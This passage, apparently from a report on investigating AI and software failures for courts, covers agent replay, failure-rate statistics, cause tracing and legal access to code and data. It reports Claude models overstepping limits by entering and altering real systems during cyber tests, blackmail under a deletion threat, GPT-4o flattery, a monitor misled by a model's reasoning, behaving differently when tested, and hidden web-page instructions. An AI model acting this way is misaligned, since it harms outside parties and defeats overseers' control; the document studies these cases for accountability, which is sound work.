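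This could settle a dispute about whether a provider had secretly changed the system prompt before an incident, but only if the provider had made its commitment beforehand. It would not explain why the model gave the answer.

### Replaying an agent

An agent's run is harder to repeat than a single answer because it also depends on databases, websites and other tools. Suppose investigators want to replay the run in which the invoice agent paid £18,400 to a fraudster. If they restart the agent with its tools connected, it may pay the fraudster again. And if the supplier database has changed since October, the agent will receive different information.

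Investigators can avoid both problems by replacing the tools with recordings of what they returned. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for a reliable replay of this kind:

- the task, starting state, code and settings stay the same;
- the ordinary software around the model behaves the same way whenever it receives the same input;
- the recording includes every outside response and scheduling decision that affected the run;
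- the replay checks that each request matches the original before it returns the recorded response.

These conditions do not require the model to be repeatable, because the recording can supply the model's responses too. That makes the replay dependable, and it can show, for example, that the scaffolding dropped a warning before it reached the model. But because the model is not running, the replay cannot show whether the model would make the same payment again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a tool for recording agents, distinguishes this kind of reconstruction from running a live model again.

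If the model does run, it may take an action that has no recorded result. The invoice agent looked up Northgate's account number in the original run, but in a replay it might ask for Northgate's phone number instead. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends deciding in advance how to handle requests that do not match, and resetting any simulated records between attempts. When a request does not match, investigators could stop the run and record that it diverged, or they could build a simulated database that can answer new requests. A simulation lets the run continue, but the result then depends partly on how well they built the simulation.

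### How many runs are enough

When investigators cannot repeat a run exactly, they can run the agent many times and count how often it does the same kind of thing. They should count actions, such as paying without checking, rather than identical texts. Even if a model gave each token in a 500-token answer a 90% probability, a new random run would have a 0.9⁵⁰⁰ chance of producing the same text, or about 1 in 10²³.

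Suppose an action has a probability p in each run, and one run does not affect the next. The chance that a single run will not show the action is 1 − p. The chance that n runs will all fail to show it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that has to equal 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). If an agent made a payment without checking in one of 2,000 runs, the best estimate of p is 0.0005, and investigators would need about 5,990 further runs. Another 2,000 runs would give only a 63% chance of seeing it again.

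But one event is weak evidence of a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 360 to 1 in 79,000, so investigators might need anywhere from about 1,100 to 237,000 runs to reproduce the failure.

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 300 runs | In 2,000 runs | In 5,990 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 14% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 79,000 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 7% |

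The same formula gives an upper limit on the action's rate when investigators never see it. With no events in 300 runs, they set (1 − p)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 and find that p is about 0.01, so the upper limit is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, there would have been a better than 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A busy system can still make many errors at a rate below this limit. An agent that makes the error in one run in 1,000 has about a 74% chance of passing a 300-run test, but if it handles 10,000 invoices a day, it will make the error about 10 times a day.

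The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble the real conditions. AECL's engineers could have run the Therac-25 a million times at a slow typing speed without seeing Malfunction 54, and the formula would have given them a misleadingly low upper limit.

### What a rate shows about one past event

If the invoice agent pays the fraudster once in 2,000 replays of its original inputs, investigators know that the model can make this mistake without anyone tampering with it. That does not establish what happened in October, since another explanation may be more likely than such a rare error.

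Suppose the log does not show whether the scaffolding passed on the warning about Northgate's account number. Investigators run the agent 2,000 times with the warning and 2,000 times without it. The agent makes the payment in one of the runs with the warning and in 1,900 of the runs without it, so the payment is 1,900 times as likely if the warning was missing.

They also need to know how often the scaffolding loses warnings. If it loses one in 1,000, the odds that the warning was missing are 1 to 999 before considering the payment. Multiplying by 1,900 gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, or a 66% probability. That could be enough in a civil case but is far too weak for a criminal conviction.

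Even the civil case is weaker than it seems, because an error rate estimated from a single payment with the warning might be too low. If the true rate were 1 in 360, the payment would be only 342 times as likely without the warning as with it, and the probability that the warning was missing would fall to about 25%. The investigators would need many more runs to rely on either figure.

A failure rate can be more useful for deciding what the developer should have known. If the agent pays fraudulent invoices in 1% of runs, 300 realistic tests before release would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If the rate is 1 in 79,000, the developer could have tested carefully and never seen the problem.

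Exact replay is stronger evidence about a single event because it can confirm that the recorded model, inputs and seed produce that payment. But it may not answer the main question. For example, a replay could show that the model gave payment a 10% probability and the random draw selected it, but not why the probability was that high. To find that out, investigators have to change the inputs or examine the model, as in counterfactual tests.

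### When the original conditions are gone

Even with perfect arithmetic, investigators cannot rerun a model that no longer exists. Providers retire old models, and customers who reach a model over the internet have no copy of its weights. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 published studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could run only five and fully reproduced none. The figures do not show how often a retired or altered model caused the problem, but published studies should be easier to repeat than most incidents, since their authors expected others to check them.

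A provider can also change a model while keeping its name, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. *NovaFabric* (2026), a later document about the recording tool, describes providers changing both the weights and the choice of model that handles a request without notice. The document promotes a product and gives no measurement of how often this happens, but a single change between the incident and the replay can mislead an investigator. If the new version refuses to pay the fraudster, the old one may have behaved differently, or the company may have fixed the fault.

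The provider can prevent this by keeping the old weights and the software that ran them, at least while an investigation is possible. A customer can do the same with an open model. Keeping the weights alone is not enough for an exact replay, because the answers can depend heavily on the hardware.

Websites present a different problem because an outsider may control them. Suppose an agent follows hidden instructions on a fraudster's web page, and the fraudster deletes the instructions an hour later. An investigator who sends the agent back to the page will see the agent behave properly. The log will still contain the correct address, but the evidence will be gone unless the company saved the page as the agent received it.

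A company can also destroy evidence by repairing the damage. If the invoice agent had stored the fraudster's account number in its memory in March, the company would correct the number when it discovered the fraud. An agent replayed with the corrected memory would pay the real Northgate, so the replay would not reproduce the failure. The company should copy the memory before changing it, just as investigators of the Camry crashes would have wanted the engine computer's memory before anyone restarted the car.

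Finally, a model might recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Investigators could unintentionally give it clues, such as a simulated bank with an obviously invented name or customers who all have the same address. If the model then became more careful, 300 runs without an error would put an upper limit on its error rate in tests but not in real work.

Exact replay largely avoids this problem because the model receives the same text as it did in October, with no new clue that it is in a test. The risk arises when investigators fill gaps in the record, or when the agent takes a new path and the simulation has to invent a reply. Investigators can reduce the risk by building the simulation from real records and by checking whether the model's reasoning mentions a test, though a model could detect a test without mentioning it there.

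## Finding the cause when behaviour was learned

Investigators who can reproduce a failure still have to find its cause. The invoice agent's payment had four possible explanations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The possible causes there also include poisoned training data and an update to the model.

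Investigators can separate these causes by changing one layer of the system at a time and keeping the rest the same.

| Layer | What investigators change |
|---|---|
| Serving software | Run the same model and input on a server known to work |
| System prompt and scaffolding | Restore an earlier version, or remove one instruction |
| Context and tools | Alter one document, tool result or permission |
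| Weights | Give the same input to another version of the model |
| Training | Train again from the same starting point with one change |

Working down the table makes sense because the upper layers are easier to test, and a fault in them can make tests of the lower layers unreliable. For example, answers from a broken server are poor evidence about the weights. But investigators should not stop at the first fault they find, because several layers can contribute to one failure.

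### Serving software

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline looked like normal variation at first but came from three bugs in the systems that ran the models. The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. The second was a misconfiguration that corrupted some of the output. The third was in a compiler, a tool that translates code for a chip, and disrupted the step that picks out the most probable tokens.

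The bugs overlapped, which made them hard to tell apart. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes Anthropic's dates for two of them. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. The other affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. FAUN.dev lists fixes from 2 to 18 September, as Anthropic corrected different models and cloud services in turn.

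Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had missed the decline. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they could not easily examine the bad answers people complained about. Some users suspected that Anthropic was running worse models at busy times to save money. The company denied this, but outsiders could not check because customers see only the answer, not the server that produced it.

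### System prompt and scaffolding

xAI blamed this layer twice in 2025. After the "white genocide" episode that May, the company said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It did not name the person. It began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see later changes.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update to the code around the model had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. It removed instructions and tested the results to find the ones responsible, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. This is the right kind of test, but xAI did not publish the rates it measured. The result also doesn't rule out the weights as a cause, since another model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler.

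A 2026 case shows how investigators can rule out a model's weights as the cause of a failure. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about various problems for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced them to three changes to the product, each of which affected different users at different times. Customers who used the same models directly, rather than through Claude Code, were not affected. If the same weights work properly outside a product, the fault is probably in the product.

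### Context and tools

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a cybersecurity test when it accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to break into. It tried to end the test, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried seven more times. It also looked for other ways to finish the task, and entered a system belonging to someone unconnected with the test. Anthropic found the incident in August and described it in September, in an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during tests.

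The broken command looks like an important cause, and Anthropic tested this idea on a different model that had also lost its target. When that model had a working way to quit without penalty, it abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of discovering the loss. Anthropic had not yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth, so it is only a reasonable guess that a working command would have prevented that incident.

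### Weights and training

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is a clear example of a fault in the weights whose cause in training is uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and gave users more balanced answers.

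The change to the system prompt helped even though the fault was in the new weights. A successful fix therefore does not always show which layer caused the problem.

OpenAI was less sure which part of the training was responsible. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI gave no measurements of each change's effect.

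When training changes interact, finding the cause of a behaviour can take many training runs. In a hypothetical example, a model flatters users in 5% of conversations before an update, 7% with any one of three changes, 10% with any two and 40% with all three. Engineers who test each change alone will see little effect. If they instead remove one change from the finished update, flattery will fall from 40% to 10% whichever one they choose, so each will look like the main cause. Testing every combination requires eight versions of the model (2³) for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

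### Four Claude models in real systems

The four Claude incidents required investigators to look at almost every layer. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

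| Model | What it did | How it described the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | A simulation |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name | A replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered the system of a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and changed its data | Real, but part of the exercise |
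| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's system after failing to end the test | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. The company then thought they were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what a model's developers intend. In September it changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

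The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real. To study this, Anthropic read the models' reasoning traces, asked them questions partway through replays, edited the records to see what changed, and examined the models' internal activity.

It also put other models in the same position. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 always held back. The misconfiguration was the same for both, so the difference must come from the models. But Opus 5 almost never held back in a replay of the research model's incident. The replays also lasted only one turn and started from another model's actions, so they are weak evidence of how Opus 5 would have behaved from the beginning.

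### Counterfactual tests

Editing the record is a counterfactual test, especially useful when two explanations predict different results. Opus 4.7 might have attacked the real company because it did not realise the company was real, or because it assumed it had permission. Anthropic added evidence against each explanation and ran the model again.

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system |
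|---|---:|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. The model had already written in its reasoning trace that the company was real, so the trace is consistent with the test result. Evidence about permission had a large effect, and most of what the model still did after the notice was reading rather than changing anything.

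In the original run, Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its actions. Adding stronger evidence of this before the model committed to the package raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the test about as often as before. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route only when the record included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

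These results are good evidence that a belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suspects that momentum also mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Counterfactual tests can also clear a model of a suspected motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on this kind of investigation, collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test that threatened it with deletion, which looked like self-preservation. But the prompt had told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, and removing this instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

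A replay rate can still be hard to apply to a single event. The research model stopped its attack by itself, but when Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were closely linked, a model that did not stop early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

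Of the tools for the deeper layers, counterfactual tests would probably best satisfy the *Daubert* test for expert evidence, because another expert with the weights and the record can repeat them and the sampling error is easy to calculate. In a simulated version of the exercise, for example, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, with a margin of error from chance alone of about six percentage points.

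The opposing lawyer would also point to other sources of error. Anthropic warns that its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rate. In the longer replays, a Claude model simulated the tools' responses, and language models judged most of the results. Nobody knows how often the simulated responses or the judgments were wrong in ways that mattered. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions.

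### Comparing versions from training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Investigators can test these copies to find out when a behaviour appeared, or train two new versions from the same checkpoint to see whether a particular change to the training affects the behaviour.

Anthropic did both for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that favour continuing its task. It ran models through 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke this and scored their behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training averaged about 5.2, and the finished model averaged 4.1. A version trained from the same checkpoint with more exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, averaged 2.8.

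The extra exercises probably help, and the training Mythos 5 did receive seems to have reduced the problem without removing it. This does not prove that the exercises would have prevented the incident. The scores come from simulations, and the comparison involves one training run of each kind, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the difference. Anthropic has not published an error rate that includes this variation. An expert could fairly tell a court that the exercises reduce biased reasoning in these tests, but a judge might exclude a claim about their effect on one real incident, as Selna excluded the software experts' opinions on the cause of St. John's crash.

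### Tracing behaviour to training data

The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs that rewarded it. The simplest way to check is to search the training records for similar behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes for cases where the model had done something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it because its surroundings were simulated. It found this in about one in 4,000 episodes. Many of these cases came from faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model used a colleague's payment card on the grounds that it was in a test environment.

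The behaviour in training closely resembled the incident, but it became less common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training consistently rewarded it. Anthropic found no single root cause. The search can show that a model met similar situations in training, but not that those episodes caused what it did later. It can also miss a cause that looks nothing like the result. For example, a model can acquire a liking for cats from number sequences written by another model that likes cats, without the word "cat" appearing in the data.

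A more direct method estimates the influence of each training example:

influence = behaviour with the example − behaviour without it

Retraining a large model once for every example would take too much computation, so researchers estimate each example's influence from how it changes the weights. But even exact figures can mislead. Suppose a tiny model copies the majority of its five training examples, four of which are "pay" and one "ask", so it pays. If an investigator removes any one of the "pay" examples, three remain and the model still pays, so each has an influence of zero. Yet the model pays only because of those four examples together.

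A court would need to know how often a tracing method picks out examples that did not affect the behaviour, and how often it misses examples that did. Anthropic did not report these rates for its search, which relied on language models to recognise the behaviour. A party could more safely use the search to prove that a developer's records contained warning signs than to prove where a behaviour came from.

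### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes as it runs and try to work out what they represent. In principle, this could reveal a motive that never appears in the model's written output.

Anthropic used two tools to study the incidents. A natural language autoencoder turns a snapshot of the model's activity into a paragraph of English. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of those actions (19%), the autoencoder described something as real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that the surroundings were simulated. The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared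 with 8.2% in comparable text.

This might mean that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. But the autoencoder's descriptions can include fabricated details, and some have an innocent explanation. For example, the description "building a justification for continuing" was produced while the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own, and it trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers more because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

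Interpretability evidence would therefore be the hardest to use in court. Anthropic gives no error rate for using either tool to detect a hidden belief, and experts do not agree on what it would mean for a model to have one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that even investigators who have the weights and training data face the challenge of explaining their findings to a court.

Researchers could measure the error rate by testing the tools on models whose motives they already know, as they have done by hiding an objective in a model and asking teams to find it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a stricter test with two models that take the same harmful action, one deliberately and the other by mistake. A reliable method should identify only the first model's action as deliberate. Repeating the test with many pairs would show how often investigators misjudge a mistake as deliberate.

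### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check its account of what the model wrote and did. But outsiders cannot repeat the internal measurements or the search for a cause in training without the weights and training records.

They also have to trust Anthropic's count of the incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 case. Its second covered about 481 million, starting with a scan that picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. A Claude model then reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

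Using one model to review another calls for caution, because the reviewed model's reasoning can mislead the reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's reviewer may have been better, but an outsider would want to test it in the same way. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to further transcripts and to staff.

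### Which cause counts

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the misconfiguration and states that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic accepts that properly cutting the tests off from the internet would have prevented the incidents. But it treats the models' behaviour as a second failure, because they kept going for hours against real systems.

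A separate incident supports Anthropic's view. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's staff had given it internet access on purpose, so the misconfiguration cannot explain those actions.

Sources also disagree about what to call the behaviour. The warning-shot essay reserves "misalignment" for a model that knew it was violating the user's intent, and calls harm that a model did not realise it was causing a mistake. By that definition Opus 4.7 may have made a mistake, since it usually answered that it had permission. Anthropic counts the model's failure to check as recklessness, and therefore as misalignment. The choice affects the remedy, because clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misunderstood its permission, but not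 for one that knows the limits and ignores them.

An earlier cause might be a choice Anthropic made in training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, the first with early exercises in accepting limits, and the second without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

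Others would blame the decision to put a system into use. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update even though some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, because other tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. In the Claude incidents, the equivalent decision was to run the models without their safeguards and without making sure the tests were isolated. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but also the exercises themselves.

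These explanations are compatible, because removing any one of several causes may be enough to prevent a failure. An engineer will want to fix all of them, but a court deciding whether a company was careless will be more interested in what its staff knew and could reasonably have done. The testers' comments on GPT-4o and the test results for the two versions of Mythos 5 may therefore be more useful to the court than anything investigators can find in the weights. The court can also divide the blame, as the jury did between Ford and Kathleen Jarvis.

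## How outsiders get access to code, data and models

People who sue a company, or who face prosecution based on its software, can ask a court for evidence the company has not published. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, companies often object that their software is a trade secret. A court can then issue a protective order, which lets named people see confidential evidence under set conditions. Those conditions largely determine how much they can find out.

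### The breathalyser code in *State v. Chun*

Twenty people charged with drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breathalyser made by Draeger. The company at first refused to show them the source code. A retired judge examining the device for the state's supreme court therefore had to rely on black-box testing, giving the machine samples of known alcohol concentration and checking its readings. He found it reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the court gave the defendants a chance to have the code analysed at their own expense (*State v. Chun*, 2007).

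In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted that there is considerable logic behind black-box testing, since how a machine works may not matter if it keeps giving the right answer. The court allowed the code review anyway because the defendants' constitutional rights were at stake. It then considered four main issues the review had raised.

| Issue in the code | What it did | The court's view |
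|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cell correction | Raised some readings to make up for an ageing sensor | Sound, but the state must recalibrate machines every six months |
| Weighted averaging | Gave more weight to air from the end of a breath | Sound |
| Disabled error detection | Stopped the machine from shutting down after a catastrophic error | The state must restore it, but its absence could not cause a wrong report |
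| Buffer overflow | Lost a reading when a driver gave a third breath | Could cause a wrong report |

The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell. It reports the lowest acceptable reading and drops everything after the second decimal place. If the results from the first two breaths are too far apart, the driver gives a third breath, which makes six readings. Draeger's programmer had reserved space for only four readings, and the overflow altered the fuel-cell reading from the second breath.

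Suppose a driver gives these three breaths, in a state where the legal limit is 0.08:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.082 | 0.083 |

The first breath is too far from the others to count. The lowest acceptable reading is 0.079, so the machine should report 0.07, which is under the limit. But the overflow makes it skip that reading and use 0.081, so it reports 0.08. Testers who used known samples would probably have missed this, because the error occurs only when two breaths disagree and a third is taken.

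The printouts still listed all six readings correctly, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the affected results instead of discarding them. The court was less persuaded by a defence expert who counted thousands of programming errors and criticised the heavy use of global variables, as Koopman later did with Toyota's code. It treated these complaints as matters of style because there was no evidence that the features could change a result.

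The review also depended on help from Draeger. The company's expert identified the overflow, and its programmer revealed the fuel-cell correction, which both independent reviewers had missed. Experts may miss something important if an order gives them the code but no chance to question the people who wrote it.

Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that lawyers for 20 people later accused the state of failing to revise the software as ordered. The court again found the device reliable.

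### The DNA program in *State v. Pickett*

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Prosecutors used the program TrueAllele to link one suspect, Corey Pickett, to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. TrueAllele analyzes mixtures of several people's DNA that are too complex for ordinary analysis. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability that the suspect contributed to the sample with the probability that an unrelated person did.

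Corey Pickett's lawyers wanted TrueAllele's source code before they cross-examined Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, which makes the software. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes the terms each side proposed for access.

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
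| Notes | Handwritten only, and surrendered to the company | Ordinary notes, with screenshots and excerpts for the expert's report |
| Tools | No means of compiling or running the code | Any software needed for the review |
| Penalty for a breach | Broad liability, including an automatic $1,000,000 fine | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Cybergenetics later dropped its demand for the expert's notes but kept most of the other conditions. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, doubted that any expert would accept all the liability for a breach. The ban on email would also have kept him from consulting biologists and statisticians while he worked.

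Perlin argued that reading the code would be impractical anyway. At ten lines an hour, one person would need about eight and a half years to read its approximately 170,000 lines. The arithmetic is right for a working year of 2,000 hours, but the estimate assumes that one person reads every line. NASA's team had reviewed Toyota's longer program in four months using analysis tools. Cybergenetics' terms would have ruled out much of that approach.

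### The case for testing outputs

Perlin had a better argument for testing, which scientists can do without reading any code. They give the program DNA mixtures whose contributors they know and see whether it identifies them. TrueAllele had been through 36 validation studies, and Cybergenetics let outsiders test the program online. Guidelines from a working group of DNA analysts called for testing and did not require code review. Testing was also the first thing to expose errors in STRmix, a competing program.

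The court found several weaknesses in this evidence. Only seven of the 36 studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None of the 36 examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. According to Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, the version used in Pickett's case was newer than any of those studied.

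The strongest evidence that reading code is worthwhile came from FST, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. FST had passed validation studies, but reviewers who obtained its code found that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without alerting the user, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. New York phased the program out.

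Testing and code review find different kinds of error. Tests are good at measuring how often a program is right on samples like those tested, while a reviewer may spot an error that occurs only under a rare condition that no test sample met. Testing is also limited for likelihood ratios. Although scientists know who contributed to a laboratory mixture, they have no independent way to check whether the right ratio is one million or ten million.

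The court ordered Cybergenetics' code and supporting documents, including bug reports, test records and change logs, disclosed under a protective order. Future defendants would have to show a particular need, and judges would weigh expert support for the request, how specific it was and how well a protective order could protect the company. Criminal Legal News reports that the court wanted the order to have "teeth", such as suspension of a lawyer's licence or prosecution for criminal contempt.

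Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused requests to review TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges thought those decisions relied too heavily on Perlin's testimony and studies, and on one another. But their ruling does not bind other states, and it covers new DNA software in criminal cases. A person suing an AI company could use the ruling's reasoning about protective orders, but not its argument based on a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial.

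### OpenAI's training data and chat logs

Lawyers who sue AI companies often care more about data than code. The New York Times and other newspapers wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its models on their articles. OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search the training data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that OpenAI controlled.

In November 2024 the newspapers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of this material, but without the original folder structure and file names, the experts could not use it to trace the articles. The newspapers said they had to redo a week's work, though they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change the newspapers had requested and denied losing any files.

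The training data survived, but the incident shows that when experts work on an opponent's computers, one mistake can destroy their results. A court can reduce this risk by requiring regular backups that neither side can delete alone.

The newspapers also wanted to see how people used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who had earlier ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats, ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. OpenAI objected that this threatened users' privacy, but Wang found that it had not explained how, with a protective order in place. The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

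A random sample of this size is good for estimating how often something happens. If ChatGPT reproduces a newspaper article in one conversation in a million, the sample should contain about 20 examples. The sample is far less useful to a family that wants to know what ChatGPT told one person, because that person's conversations are probably not in it.

### The ChatGPT product liability cases

Families' lawsuits in California allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged suicide or otherwise harmed its users. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) deals with a petition to bring these suits before one judge (JCCP 5431). The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, opposed the petition, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT.

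MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits. As of early December, there appears to be no public trial date and no public order granting or refusing access to OpenAI's models or safety tests.

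Families have had different levels of access to the chats. Raine's parents found their son's conversations on his phone. First County Bank's complaint said that OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full history of the son's chats. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died in April. The police examined Mathias's devices, and the family says it went three months without information. The father has since reviewed the conversations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that he counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions.

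These logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but the families also need evidence about why it wrote that and what OpenAI knew. The lawyer Harshita Ganesh predicts that the plaintiffs will seek internal safety evaluations, messages about product plans, and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, according to *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to please its users, so any pre-release test for flattery could be especially important.

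OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. Winning that argument might not limit discovery much, because the families also accuse OpenAI of negligence, and its safety tests would be relevant to whether it took reasonable care.

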